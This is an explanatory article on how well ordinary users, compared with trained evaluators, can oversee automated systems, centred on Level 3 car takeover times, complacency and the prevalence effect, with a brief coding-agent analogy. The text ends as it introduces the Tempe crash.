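# Human oversight when ordinary users replace trained evaluators

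## What is a person expected to do when overseeing an automated system?

In human oversight of automation, a machine carries out a task and a person stands ready to correct it. Professionals have supervised power stations, chemical plants and aircraft this way for decades. More recently, companies have begun to sell products that ordinary customers supervise.

A car with conditional automation is one such product. On certain roads the car drives itself, and the person behind the wheel may attend to something else but must drive again when the car signals that it cannot go on. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade association, the driver has "no obligation to monitor the driving environment", but a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving.

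An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on files, accounts or websites for its user, can put that user in a similar position. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to tidy up a software project and turns to other work. They later find an approval prompt, which is a message asking the user to allow or refuse one action, in this case running a command that deletes a folder. The user now has to judge a command they did not write, without having followed the work that led to it.

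### The driver's job at Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which gives engineers and regulators their vocabulary for automated cars, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the driver can stop watching but must take over when the system alerts them. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must drive without relying on the people inside to take over.

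A takeover request is a Level 3 car's signal for the driver to resume control. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first intervention. The time budget is the time between the warning and the moment when it is too late to act. A handover can succeed only if the takeover time is shorter than the time budget, and even then the driver's first intervention may be wrong. If the driver does not take over, the car may perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping by itself.

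Handovers are a normal part of using these systems. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits on one type of Level 3 system. UN Regulation 157 allows its use only on roads with controlled access and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Tunnels, road works, merges and poor weather can all end automated driving and trigger a takeover request.

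SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which it illustrates with a fire alarm that a person can notice without having watched it. A Level 2 driver has to monitor, while a Level 3 driver only has to be receptive. Takeover requests are not the only things the Level 3 driver must be receptive to. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls to the left, SAE International expects the driver to feel it and step in even if the car gives no signal. It does not expect the same if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

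SAE International also defines the user of a Level 3 system as someone "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle". The definition stipulates this ability, because the standard describes the roles that a design assigns to people, regardless of what they do. For example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. A Level 3 label is therefore not evidence that the customers who buy the car can do what the label requires of them. Finding that out requires separate tests, and the results may depend on who is tested.

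### Six assumptions about the overseer

A trained evaluator is someone a company or laboratory selects, instructs and usually pays to watch a system for faults, such as a test driver or an in-house tester. An end user is someone who uses a product for their own purposes, with no required training in overseeing it. Relying on a person to catch a system's mistakes involves six assumptions about that person, each of which may hold for a trained evaluator but fail for an end user.

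1. The overseer is paying attention. Watching is a test driver's job, whereas a customer may have bought the feature precisely in order to do something else.
2. The overseer can recognise a failure. Testers know the system's weak points and have seen it go wrong, but a customer may never have seen a failure and gets no help at all with a silent error, which is a mistake that produces no warning, failed test or other visible sign.
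3. The overseer has time to act. A tester who is already watching can spend the whole time budget on acting, while a customer spends part of it putting down a phone and working out what is going on.
4. The overseer is able to take control. Companies can pick testers for their skill and let them rehearse, whereas a customer may be out of practice or, with a coding agent, may never have learned to program.
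5. The overseer has a reason to care. Finding a fault is a success for a tester, but for a customer each check costs time and usually turns up nothing.
6. Errors come about as often in use as they did in testing. Test teams arrange failures so that there is something to measure, and a tester comes to expect them; a customer may use the product for months without meeting one.

Researchers can observe whether people pay attention, but the result depends on who is in the seat. In a study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners, rode through real traffic jams in a car that appeared to drive itself but was driven by a hidden human. The assessors were told they didn't have to keep their eyes on the road. They generally did anyway, looking for conflicts ahead and staying physically ready to intervene. The rides were short and there was no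 comparison group of ordinary drivers, so the study doesn't show how much of this vigilance came from expertise. Still, a trial that used only such people would reveal little about drivers who look away when told they may.

### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually worked. People can become complacent without being lazy or explicitly believing that the system is infallible. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. One said they examined the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

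The interviewees checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or confident in the system, which is mostly sensible. But after a run of successes, people check less on every later task, including the one that goes wrong. They may also not notice that they have stopped checking. Several interviewees realised this only afterwards, when an output broke their expectations. In one case, the output cited an article that did not exist. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this pattern is, but they suggest that users do not always know when their own oversight has lapsed.

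*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this matters. It discusses process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, where operators watched automatic controls and took over in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The person considered too unreliable for routine work therefore gets the hardest interventions, often with little thought given to supporting them.

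Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need for those interventions. An experienced plant operator can change a setting in a few moves and bring the output smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may now control the plant like a beginner. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

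A person overseeing a system also needs to know its current state, and even a skilled person needs time to learn it. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly without that preparation acts on minimal information. A driver who looks up from a book on a motorway is in a similar position.

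Operators have difficulty keeping watch over an automated system. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When the computer makes decisions faster, and on more factors, than a person could, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

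She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training that human. She suggested regular periods of manual control or practice on simulators. These remedies assume an employer who can schedule them, but nobody does this for car owners or people who subscribe to coding agents.

Bainbridge's paper argues from industrial experience, and some parts of it apply to ordinary users better than others. Most owners of a Level 3 car still drive it manually on ordinary roads, so their basic skills should fade less than those of an operator who only watches. The paper's points about situational knowledge and attention still apply to these drivers. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that systems had become faster and more reliable but the ironies persisted. Greater reliability can even make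 the overseer's job harder, because failures become rarer.

### The prevalence effect

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have mostly studied it with visual search, in which a participant looks at an image and reports whether it contains a target. In the best-known experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one. When only 1% of images did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Only the frequency of targets changed, yet this would be a fall from 93% to 70% in catch rate, the share of real errors or dangerous actions that an overseer stops or corrects.

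Signal detection theory offers a way to ask what has changed in the searcher. Let H be the share of targets that a person reports and F the share of empty images in which they wrongly report one. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Then

- sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), which measures how well the person can tell targets from everything else;
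- the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target.

Suppose a searcher catches 93% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of empty images. That gives d′ of about 2.95 and c of 0. If the searcher becomes more reluctant to report a target but can still distinguish targets from empty images equally well, c rises while d′ stays the same. With c at about 0.95, the catch rate drops to 70% and false alarms fall below 1%.

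This is roughly what the experiments find. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a condition with rare targets and one with targets in about half the images. The criterion moved towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, and sensitivity showed no significant change. The true shift is probably smaller, because larger studies tended to report smaller shifts, which suggests that small studies with dramatic results were more likely to be published. The shift was also greater when experimenters told participants after every image whether they had been right, and few people who oversee a car or an agent get feedback like that. On the other hand, larger drops in target frequency went with larger shifts, and a good product may fail far less often than the 2–5%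 of images that contained targets in most of the experiments. There is little data at such low rates.

Some researchers doubt that the missing is so deep-seated. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that participants who seldom meet a target start to answer hastily, and that they can correct many of their misses if the experimenter lets them change an answer. This could help when a user can undo an agent's actions, but much less in a car at speed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often the minds of 60 members of the public wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*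 reports that people are less prone to the effect when they want to do the task well for its own sake. A tester may have that kind of interest in finding faults, but a driver who just wants to get home seems less likely to have it.

Training, however, does not obviously protect against this. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in the criterion shift between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Beyond laboratory tasks with letters and shapes, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments in which drivers became less likely to notice road hazards as the hazards became rarer.

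Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the separate session, although the images were the same. A hospital that relied on the separate session alone would have overestimated how many cancers its specialists catch on an ordinary day.

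## How long do drivers need to take back control?

A Level 3 driver usually gets a signal when the car needs help, unlike the radiologists in the mammogram study, who had no alarm to tell them which images showed cancer. But the driver has to respond before the time budget runs out. To find out whether drivers can do this, researchers have mainly measured takeover time, nearly always in driving simulators.

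### The steps of a takeover

A driver who is reading on a phone when the car chimes has to notice the sound, recognise what it means, look up, put the phone down, and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They also have to work out what the traffic is doing and decide on a response before they steer or brake. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the visual steps first, with the driver shifting attention from the other task back to the road and then scanning the scene. In practice the steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking around.

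Cameras and sensors can time most of the takeover. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists four common measurements, all starting at the request to take over: the time until the driver's gaze first shifts, until the eyes reach the road, until the hands reach the wheel, and until the driver first intervenes. The paper cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and process the request.

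It is much harder to time when a driver understands the scene. A driver who brakes after two seconds without noticing the lorry close behind has a short takeover time but may still cause a crash. Researchers also disagree about what counts as taking over. Many require the driver to turn the wheel by 2 degrees or move the brake pedal by 10%, while others count the press of a button.

### What 129 experiments found

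Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They took the mean takeover time for each experimental condition, such as all the takeovers by people who were reading. These 520 means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

That range is so wide partly because the tasks differed greatly between experiments. In one, participants had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment with the longest mean, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

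Zhang and colleagues used three methods to find out what makes takeovers faster or slower. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, correlated takeover times with conditions across experiments, and fitted a statistical model that combined the two approaches. The within-experiment comparisons are the best evidence of cause and effect, because little else differs between the two conditions.

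| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
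| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer experiments. The other figures are better supported, but they can't simply be added together. In the combined model, for instance, picking up a handheld device adds only about 0.56 seconds when the situation is urgent and the driver is already doing something visual.

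Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to take control, because they check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly drivers can intervene from how quickly they are motivated to. The mean of 2.72 seconds mixes the two, so it doesn't measure either one. The same distinction may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although reactions slow as people get older. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

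The table's row on second takeovers may matter most for ordinary owners. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from someone who had done another shortly before. Owners may get their first request weeks after the dealer explained the system. The relevant figure for them is the time for a first takeover, which is about a second longer, and they are also less likely than the participants to be expecting the request.

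Another reason the averages are probably too low is that they leave out participants who didn't react at all, since there was no takeover time to record. Safety engineers most need to know about these cases.

### Takeovers without time pressure

Most of these experiments involved some urgency, often a broken-down or crashed car in the lane. On a real motorway, many handovers will be routine, such as when the car approaches its exit. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested routine handovers in a simulator, with no hazard ahead. The 26 participants either read a newspaper or monitored the automation, and took control when the car asked them to.

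Drivers in a simulator study took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to the University of Southampton's press release *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading were slower and varied more. The spread is striking because the requests to take over came at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers can't have been very surprised by them.

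The slowest drivers could presumably have gone faster in an emergency. But Eriksson and Stanton were concerned about designers who take a time limit from emergency experiments, such as seven seconds, and apply it to every handover. In the press release, Eriksson warns that drivers who have to rush may swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Those reactions may be acceptable when they avoid a crash, but on an ordinary approach to an exit they create a new danger for other road users.

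### How much time should the car give?

After a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, many studies adopted seven seconds as the time drivers get to take back control. Even in that experiment, drivers given seven seconds had poor awareness of the situation around them. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found suggested times from 5 to 15 seconds.

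They propose to calculate the budget for each handover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has to deal with the situation after first touching the controls, and it also absorbs errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues calculated it for ten studies by subtracting the takeover times from the suggested time budgets. The average buffer was 6.00 seconds, and the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds. On these figures, drivers need most of the budget after they first touch the controls, which is when the usual measurement stops.

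The suggested time budgets are weaker evidence than they look, though. Liang and colleagues tabulate eleven studies as examples. In eight of them, the researchers suggested a budget at least as long as the longest they tested, and in two of those eight they tested only one. If researchers compare four seconds with seven and recommend seven, they have shown that four is worse but not that seven is enough.

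More time does not always help. One reviewed study tested time budgets of up to 60 seconds and settled on 10 as a compromise between safety and efficiency. Drivers may treat a request as a false alarm if it comes long before they can see any reason for it. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline, but nobody has yet measured where the peak lies. It probably differs between people, since older participants in another reviewed study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

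To adapt the time budget to the driver, a car would have to predict that driver's takeover time before issuing the request. Steering and pedal sensors can show whether someone is physically ready, and cameras can follow their gaze. Liang and colleagues regard gaze as a strong predictor of delay, but cameras work less well in poor light or when something blocks their view. Cars already on the road mostly use a fixed budget. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds, which matches the UN rule quoted by Eriksson that a minimum risk manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the request.

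This applies only when the car can predict when it will reach its limit, as with the end of a permitted stretch of motorway or a construction site. If an obstacle suddenly enters the lane, the car can't give the driver ten seconds to take over. Liang leaves such cases out of the thesis on the grounds that the car has to handle them itself.

### How many takeovers come too late?

A budget of seven seconds is more than twice the average takeover time, but crashes come from the slowest drivers. Takeover times are typically skewed, with many around two or three seconds and a long tail of slow ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and the spread rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver tend to lengthen the tail as well.

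The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that individual takeover times have a mean m of 3 seconds and a standard deviation s of 1.5 seconds, and that they follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. That bell curve has

- variance σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²), so σ ≈ 0.472;
- mean μ = ln m − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987.

The share of takeovers that last longer than a budget b is 1 − Φ((ln b − μ)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With a budget of seven seconds, about 2.1% of takeovers would be late, or 21,200 per million requests. With ten seconds, about 0.27% would be late, or 2,700 per million. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each make one request a day would reach a million requests in 100 days.

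At 130 km/h a car travels about 36 metres every second. The average driver in this example intervenes after 108 metres. The late drivers have still not touched the controls when the car reaches its limit, which is after 253 metres with a seven-second budget and 361 metres with a ten-second budget.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. The table below repeats the calculation with means and standard deviations for individual drivers from two experiments, one by Körber and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues. Liang and colleagues list both. The log-normal shape is again an assumption.

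| Drivers | Mean | Standard deviation | Late per million, 7 s budget | Late per million, 10 s budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3.00 s | 1.50 s | 21,200 | 2,700 |
| Young, no other task, urgent event, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s | 1,700 | 50 |
| Older, reading, no urgency, light traffic | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 83,000 | 12,000 |

The older readers had no reason to hurry, which partly explains the gap between the last two rows. Their mean is less than two seconds longer, but the calculated number of late takeovers with a ten-second time budget is over 200 times as high. These numbers also depend on the shape of the curve. If the times in the first row followed an ordinary symmetric bell curve, only one or two per million would exceed ten seconds, instead of 2,700.

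Using the best-known published figures in this formula would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45, but that standard deviation measures how much the means of 520 experimental conditions differ. Averaging within a condition hides the differences between its drivers, while differences in urgency and experimental design add variation unrelated to individual drivers. The 1.45 is close to the 1.5 in the example only by coincidence.

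A smooth curve fitted to data from alert volunteers also can't account for drivers who have fallen asleep. If one driver in a thousand were asleep, they alone would add about 1,000 late takeovers per million, and extending the time budget from seven seconds to ten would hardly reduce that number. Zhang and colleagues mention sleeping drivers when they caution against using their results to estimate crash rates or set a safe time budget.

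A late takeover does not necessarily cause a crash. The car may slow down and stop by itself, and it may have reached its limit only because the mapped road ends. The calculation gives the number of times the car would have to handle the situation without its driver.

### After the driver has taken over

A driver can also take over in good time and then drive badly. Zhang and colleagues note that several experiments found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had a heavy mental workload or little time. Another meta-analysis, of 51 studies, linked shorter takeover times to higher accelerations, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. A short takeover time is therefore a poor measure of safety, but this doesn't show that reacting quickly is harmful, because urgent events produce both quick reactions and crashes. *Post-Takeover Proficiency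 in Conditionally Automated Driving* treats the return to stable driving as a separate phase. It cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake and then could do nothing more to prevent a collision.

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) examined where drivers look during a handover in real traffic. Thirty Volvo employees, none of them test drivers, travelled on a ring road in Gothenburg in a car that seemed to drive itself. A person in the back seat was actually driving, but the participants believed this person was only supervising. Participants could read or use their phones. Four times in about an hour, the car sounded a tone and gave them six seconds to take over by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel.

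During manual driving, the participants looked at the road ahead about 75% of the time. With the automation on, this fell to 41%, and one participant looked away for about five minutes. When asked to take back control, they looked at the instrument display behind the wheel, where a message and a shrinking red bar showed how much time was left. One second after the request, only 8% of gazes were on the road. The share returned to its normal level after about 15 seconds. At 80 km/h, a car covers 333 metres in that time.

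*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis, reports takeover results from the same drives. Every driver switched the automation off within ten seconds, but in 5% of cases the driver took control without first glancing at the road ahead. A study that measured only takeover time could have counted these cases as successes.

The design of the request probably caused some of this, since it gave people a reason to look down. A message projected onto the windscreen might work better. Practice did not obviously help, since the share of time drivers spent looking at the road did not change significantly over the four requests, although four in an hour is not much practice. What a driver was doing when the request came seemed to matter more. Drivers looking at a phone or magazine were generally slower at every step than those looking at the road.

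Simulator studies also suggest that attention recovers slowly. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014) compared handovers at regular intervals with handovers that depended on how long the driver had been looking away. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise an experiment of this kind, in which drivers who had looked away for ten seconds or more had their eyes on the road 58% of the time when the automation switched off and 80% of the time 15 to 20 seconds later.

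Estimates for steering and speed differ more. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars need about 15 seconds to regain control and can take 40 seconds to stabilise the car fully. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in a realistic setting, with no hazard after the handover, in which all drivers stabilised their driving within 5 seconds. Keeping a car in its lane on a clear road is easy, and drivers can do it before they know what is around them. The two results are therefore compatible, because the 5-second result is about handling the car, while the 15-second result is about watching the road.

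### Simulators and real cars

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage emergencies that would be unethical on a road, and they tend to get the direction of an effect right, but they are less reliable for absolute values. The finding that drivers holding a phone take longer to take back control is therefore fairly safe, but the estimated delay of 1.33 seconds is less certain.

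Simulator studies could overestimate or underestimate takeover times. Participants know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to respond or more willing to take risks. Many simulators also lack the physical sensations of braking and turning that help drivers control a car. Liang and colleagues note that takeovers can be much quicker in real cars, with a mean of 1.14 seconds across four manufacturers' road tests. But those manufacturers use test drivers, so the difference may not be due to the setting alone.

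*Automation Aftereffects* tested 17 Volvo employees in a real car on a test track. They followed another vehicle until it moved aside to reveal a road-work zone simulated with cones. Each employee encountered the zone while driving manually, after 4.5 minutes of automated driving, and after 14 minutes of automated driving. They played a game on a tablet during the automated driving.

Mean takeover time was 2.91 seconds after the short period and 3.53 after the long one, so these drivers were no faster than the average simulator participant. But they drove well afterwards, whereas simulator studies had reported late reactions, more aggressive manoeuvres and crashes. Nobody hit a cone, and they began steering around the zone slightly earlier than when they had driven manually throughout. Their top speed in the zone was about 1 metre per second higher, and they cornered a little harder.

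Pipkorn's thesis suggests that a good part of the difference comes from timing. In the typical simulator study, the request to take over and the hazard appear at the same moment. Drivers using automation first have to put down a phone and find the pedals, while the manual drivers they are compared with already have their hands on the wheel. The automated group therefore reacts later even if automation hasn't affected their driving skill. On the test track, the request came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones came into view, so most drivers were ready by then.

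A further track experiment in the thesis supports this. After 30 minutes of automated driving, participants got a request to take back control either 18 or 9 seconds before they would have reached an object in their lane. Another vehicle hid the object at first. The two groups took a similar time to look up, grip the wheel and switch off the automation. Those with the earlier request generally braked sooner, even before the object was visible, and all participants avoided it.

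The thesis contrasts this with an experiment in which 76 people supervised a very reliable Level 2 system for 30 minutes and then met a similar obstacle without any request to take over. Some crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle. All of those who crashed had reported high trust in the system, and interviews suggested that they had expected the car to avoid the obstacle. A clear request seems to help by giving drivers time to prepare and making them aware that the job is now theirs.

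These results are encouraging for planned handovers, but the conditions were mild. The cars on the cone course travelled at up to about 70 km/h, and the participants had already driven through the cones and knew that requests would come. They had also practised holding down the two buttons that switched off the automation, but after 14 minutes of automated driving, 4 of the 17 let go of them too early and had to try again.

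## Do trained test drivers take over better than ordinary drivers?

California requires companies testing automated cars on its public roads to report disengagements, when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first round of these reports, covering September 2014 to November 2015. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times for 652 system failures, in which the car detected a problem and alerted its test driver. The drivers took control in 0.83 seconds on average, less than a third of the 2.72-second average in the meta-analysis of mostly simulated takeovers.

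On average, the professionals took over three times as fast as ordinary drivers, but most of that difference probably has little to do with skill, because the two groups were doing different jobs.

### What the 0.83 seconds measures

The Californian test drivers were watching the road, and Dixit and colleagues describe them as "constantly alert". They had formal training and instructions to take control whenever they felt it necessary, even just for comfort. Many of the simulator participants, by contrast, were reading or holding a phone when the request to take over came.

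California measures takeover time from the alert, as most simulator studies do. A driver who is already watching the road may have seen the problem before the alert, while one who is reading still has to look up.

The 0.87-second average in the stop-sign experiment suggests that people with no special training can be just as quick when they are paying attention. Dixit and colleagues also cite a 1997 study that found an average braking time of 0.82 seconds in test vehicles, so the Californian figure looks like the normal reaction time of an alert person. In the 1997 study, drivers took about 0.27 seconds longer to brake in their own cars, and Dixit and colleagues expect reactions to slow similarly once people own automated cars.

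The roads differed too. Level 3 systems work mainly on motorways, but 639 of the 652 failures happened on ordinary streets. The 13 failures on highways and motorways averaged 1.00 seconds, but 13 cases are too few to establish a difference.

Mercedes-Benz's cars disengaged about 980 times per 1,000 miles, while Google's did so about once. Yet the average reaction times at the two companies were almost identical, so drivers who are watching the road don't seem to need frequent disengagements to react quickly. Reaction times varied more at Mercedes-Benz, where the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds, than at Google, where it was 0.53. If the times follow a log-normal curve, about 3% of takeovers at Mercedes-Benz took longer than three seconds, compared with 0.6% at Google.

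The 0.83-second figure covers only failures that the car detected. Test drivers are also meant to catch errors the car misses, and the reports contain some evidence that they do. Google listed 69 occasions when the driver had to take over for safety without an alert from the car. It then simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. In the simulations, the car crashed in 13 cases. The other 56 involved problems such as misreading traffic lights or not yielding properly to pedestrians.

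Those 69 cases are all successes, because a driver who misses an error has no reason to disengage, so the reports can't show what share of errors drivers catch. Drivers failed to catch at least one. In February 2016, a Google car in autonomous mode sideswiped another vehicle after its software wrongly predicted that the other would give way.

Test drivers usually act before any alert. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) found that the human driver started 86% of the disengagements that companies reported in California for 2022 and 2023, sometimes out of caution. This makes testing safer, but it also cuts short many situations in which a customer would still be looking at a phone, so the tests don't show how those situations would have ended.

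The early Californian data also contain a hint of complacency. Reaction times rose as each company's cars covered more miles, and Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust. The correlations are weak, at 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. The mileage is also the company's running total rather than the individual driver's. New drivers, or software updates that changed the mix of failures, could have produced the same trend.

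### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared test drivers with ordinary owners fairly, using the same car, distraction and warning for both.

The closest study, *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2020), compares ordinary drivers with each other. Drivers with a high crash risk and drivers with a lower one went through the same simulated takeovers, which varied in how much time drivers had to take over and what they were doing, such as reading the news or watching a video. The lower-risk drivers braked sooner.

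Companies that screen applicants' driving records will tend to hire lower-risk people, so their test drivers may have an advantage before training. Driving experience may add to it. *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) cites a study in which novices took over worse than experienced drivers. But that comparison did not involve professional test drivers, so the size of any advantage they have on an equal task is unknown.

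### Google's trial with its own employees

In autumn 2012, Google let employees from outside its self-driving car project, later named Waymo, do something close to a test driver's job. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. The volunteers used automated Lexus cars on the freeway part of their commute. They drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then settled into a lane and switched on the automation.

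The project team told the drivers that the technology was in its early stages and that they had to pay attention all the time. The drivers signed forms promising to do so, and they knew they were on camera.

Over the following weeks, some of them stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. According to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), videos from 2013 showed employees napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph.

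All the volunteers said the system made the commute less stressful and tiring, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. They probably felt some of that relief because they were no longer paying full attention.

Google considered features that would keep drivers engaged, but decided instead to develop cars that never need a person to take over. John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, later said the company decided this a couple of days after the napping incident. He thought the drivers would have struggled to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Waymo mentions a US government study in which some participants needed up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control.

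The employees technically had a Level 2 task, but Google's conclusion also covered Level 3. Krafcik said the company had judged it unsafe to have drivers take over when an alert sounds.

This evidence is limited because Waymo didn't report how many people took part or how many stopped watching, and it was already committed to cars without handovers when it published the story. It had also made that decision partly to offer transport to people who can't drive. Still, the volunteers had stronger reasons to pay attention than most customers have, since they had made a written promise and their employer was filming them.

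Google's professional test drivers, by contrast, took an average of 0.83 seconds to take over two years later. They had different training from the volunteers, and watching was their job. It is impossible to say which difference mattered more without takeover times for the volunteers or a group that had the training but not the job.

### Experts who keep watching

The Dutch driving assessors in the traffic-jam study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues behaved very differently from Google's volunteers. They mostly kept watching the road, although they didn't have to. One assessor attributed this vigilance to "professional deformation", and another acknowledged that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often. Lapses, such as one participant briefly checking his phone, were rare.

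In nearly ten hours of driving, the eight assessors received 84 separate takeover requests and also took control 43 times without a request. Sometimes they did so because the car had left a large gap and they wanted to keep traffic flowing.

When a request did come, they checked their mirrors and looked for the cause. If they couldn't see one, some wondered whether they had missed something or made a mistake.

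A carmaker that tested a Level 3 system only on these eight people would miss the drivers who look away. It would also see fewer situations in which the car reaches its limits, since the assessors often stepped in early. And it might underestimate how confusing an unexplained takeover request is. People who had been following the traffic were sometimes puzzled, so a driver who has just looked up from a screen may be even more confused.

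Bazilinskyy and colleagues chose the assessors to find out what a licensing authority should want to see from a candidate in a driving test, and do not present them as typical. They contrast the assessors with novice users of a Level 2 car in a study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues. As the novices used the system longer, they reported doing more unrelated things at the wheel and felt less uneasy about not monitoring it closely.

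Some of the assessors' vigilance may have come from the experiment, since they had to describe their thoughts aloud and received a request about every seven minutes. Ordinary drivers might also stay fairly alert under those conditions.

### The Tempe crash

Trained staff can stop watching too. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

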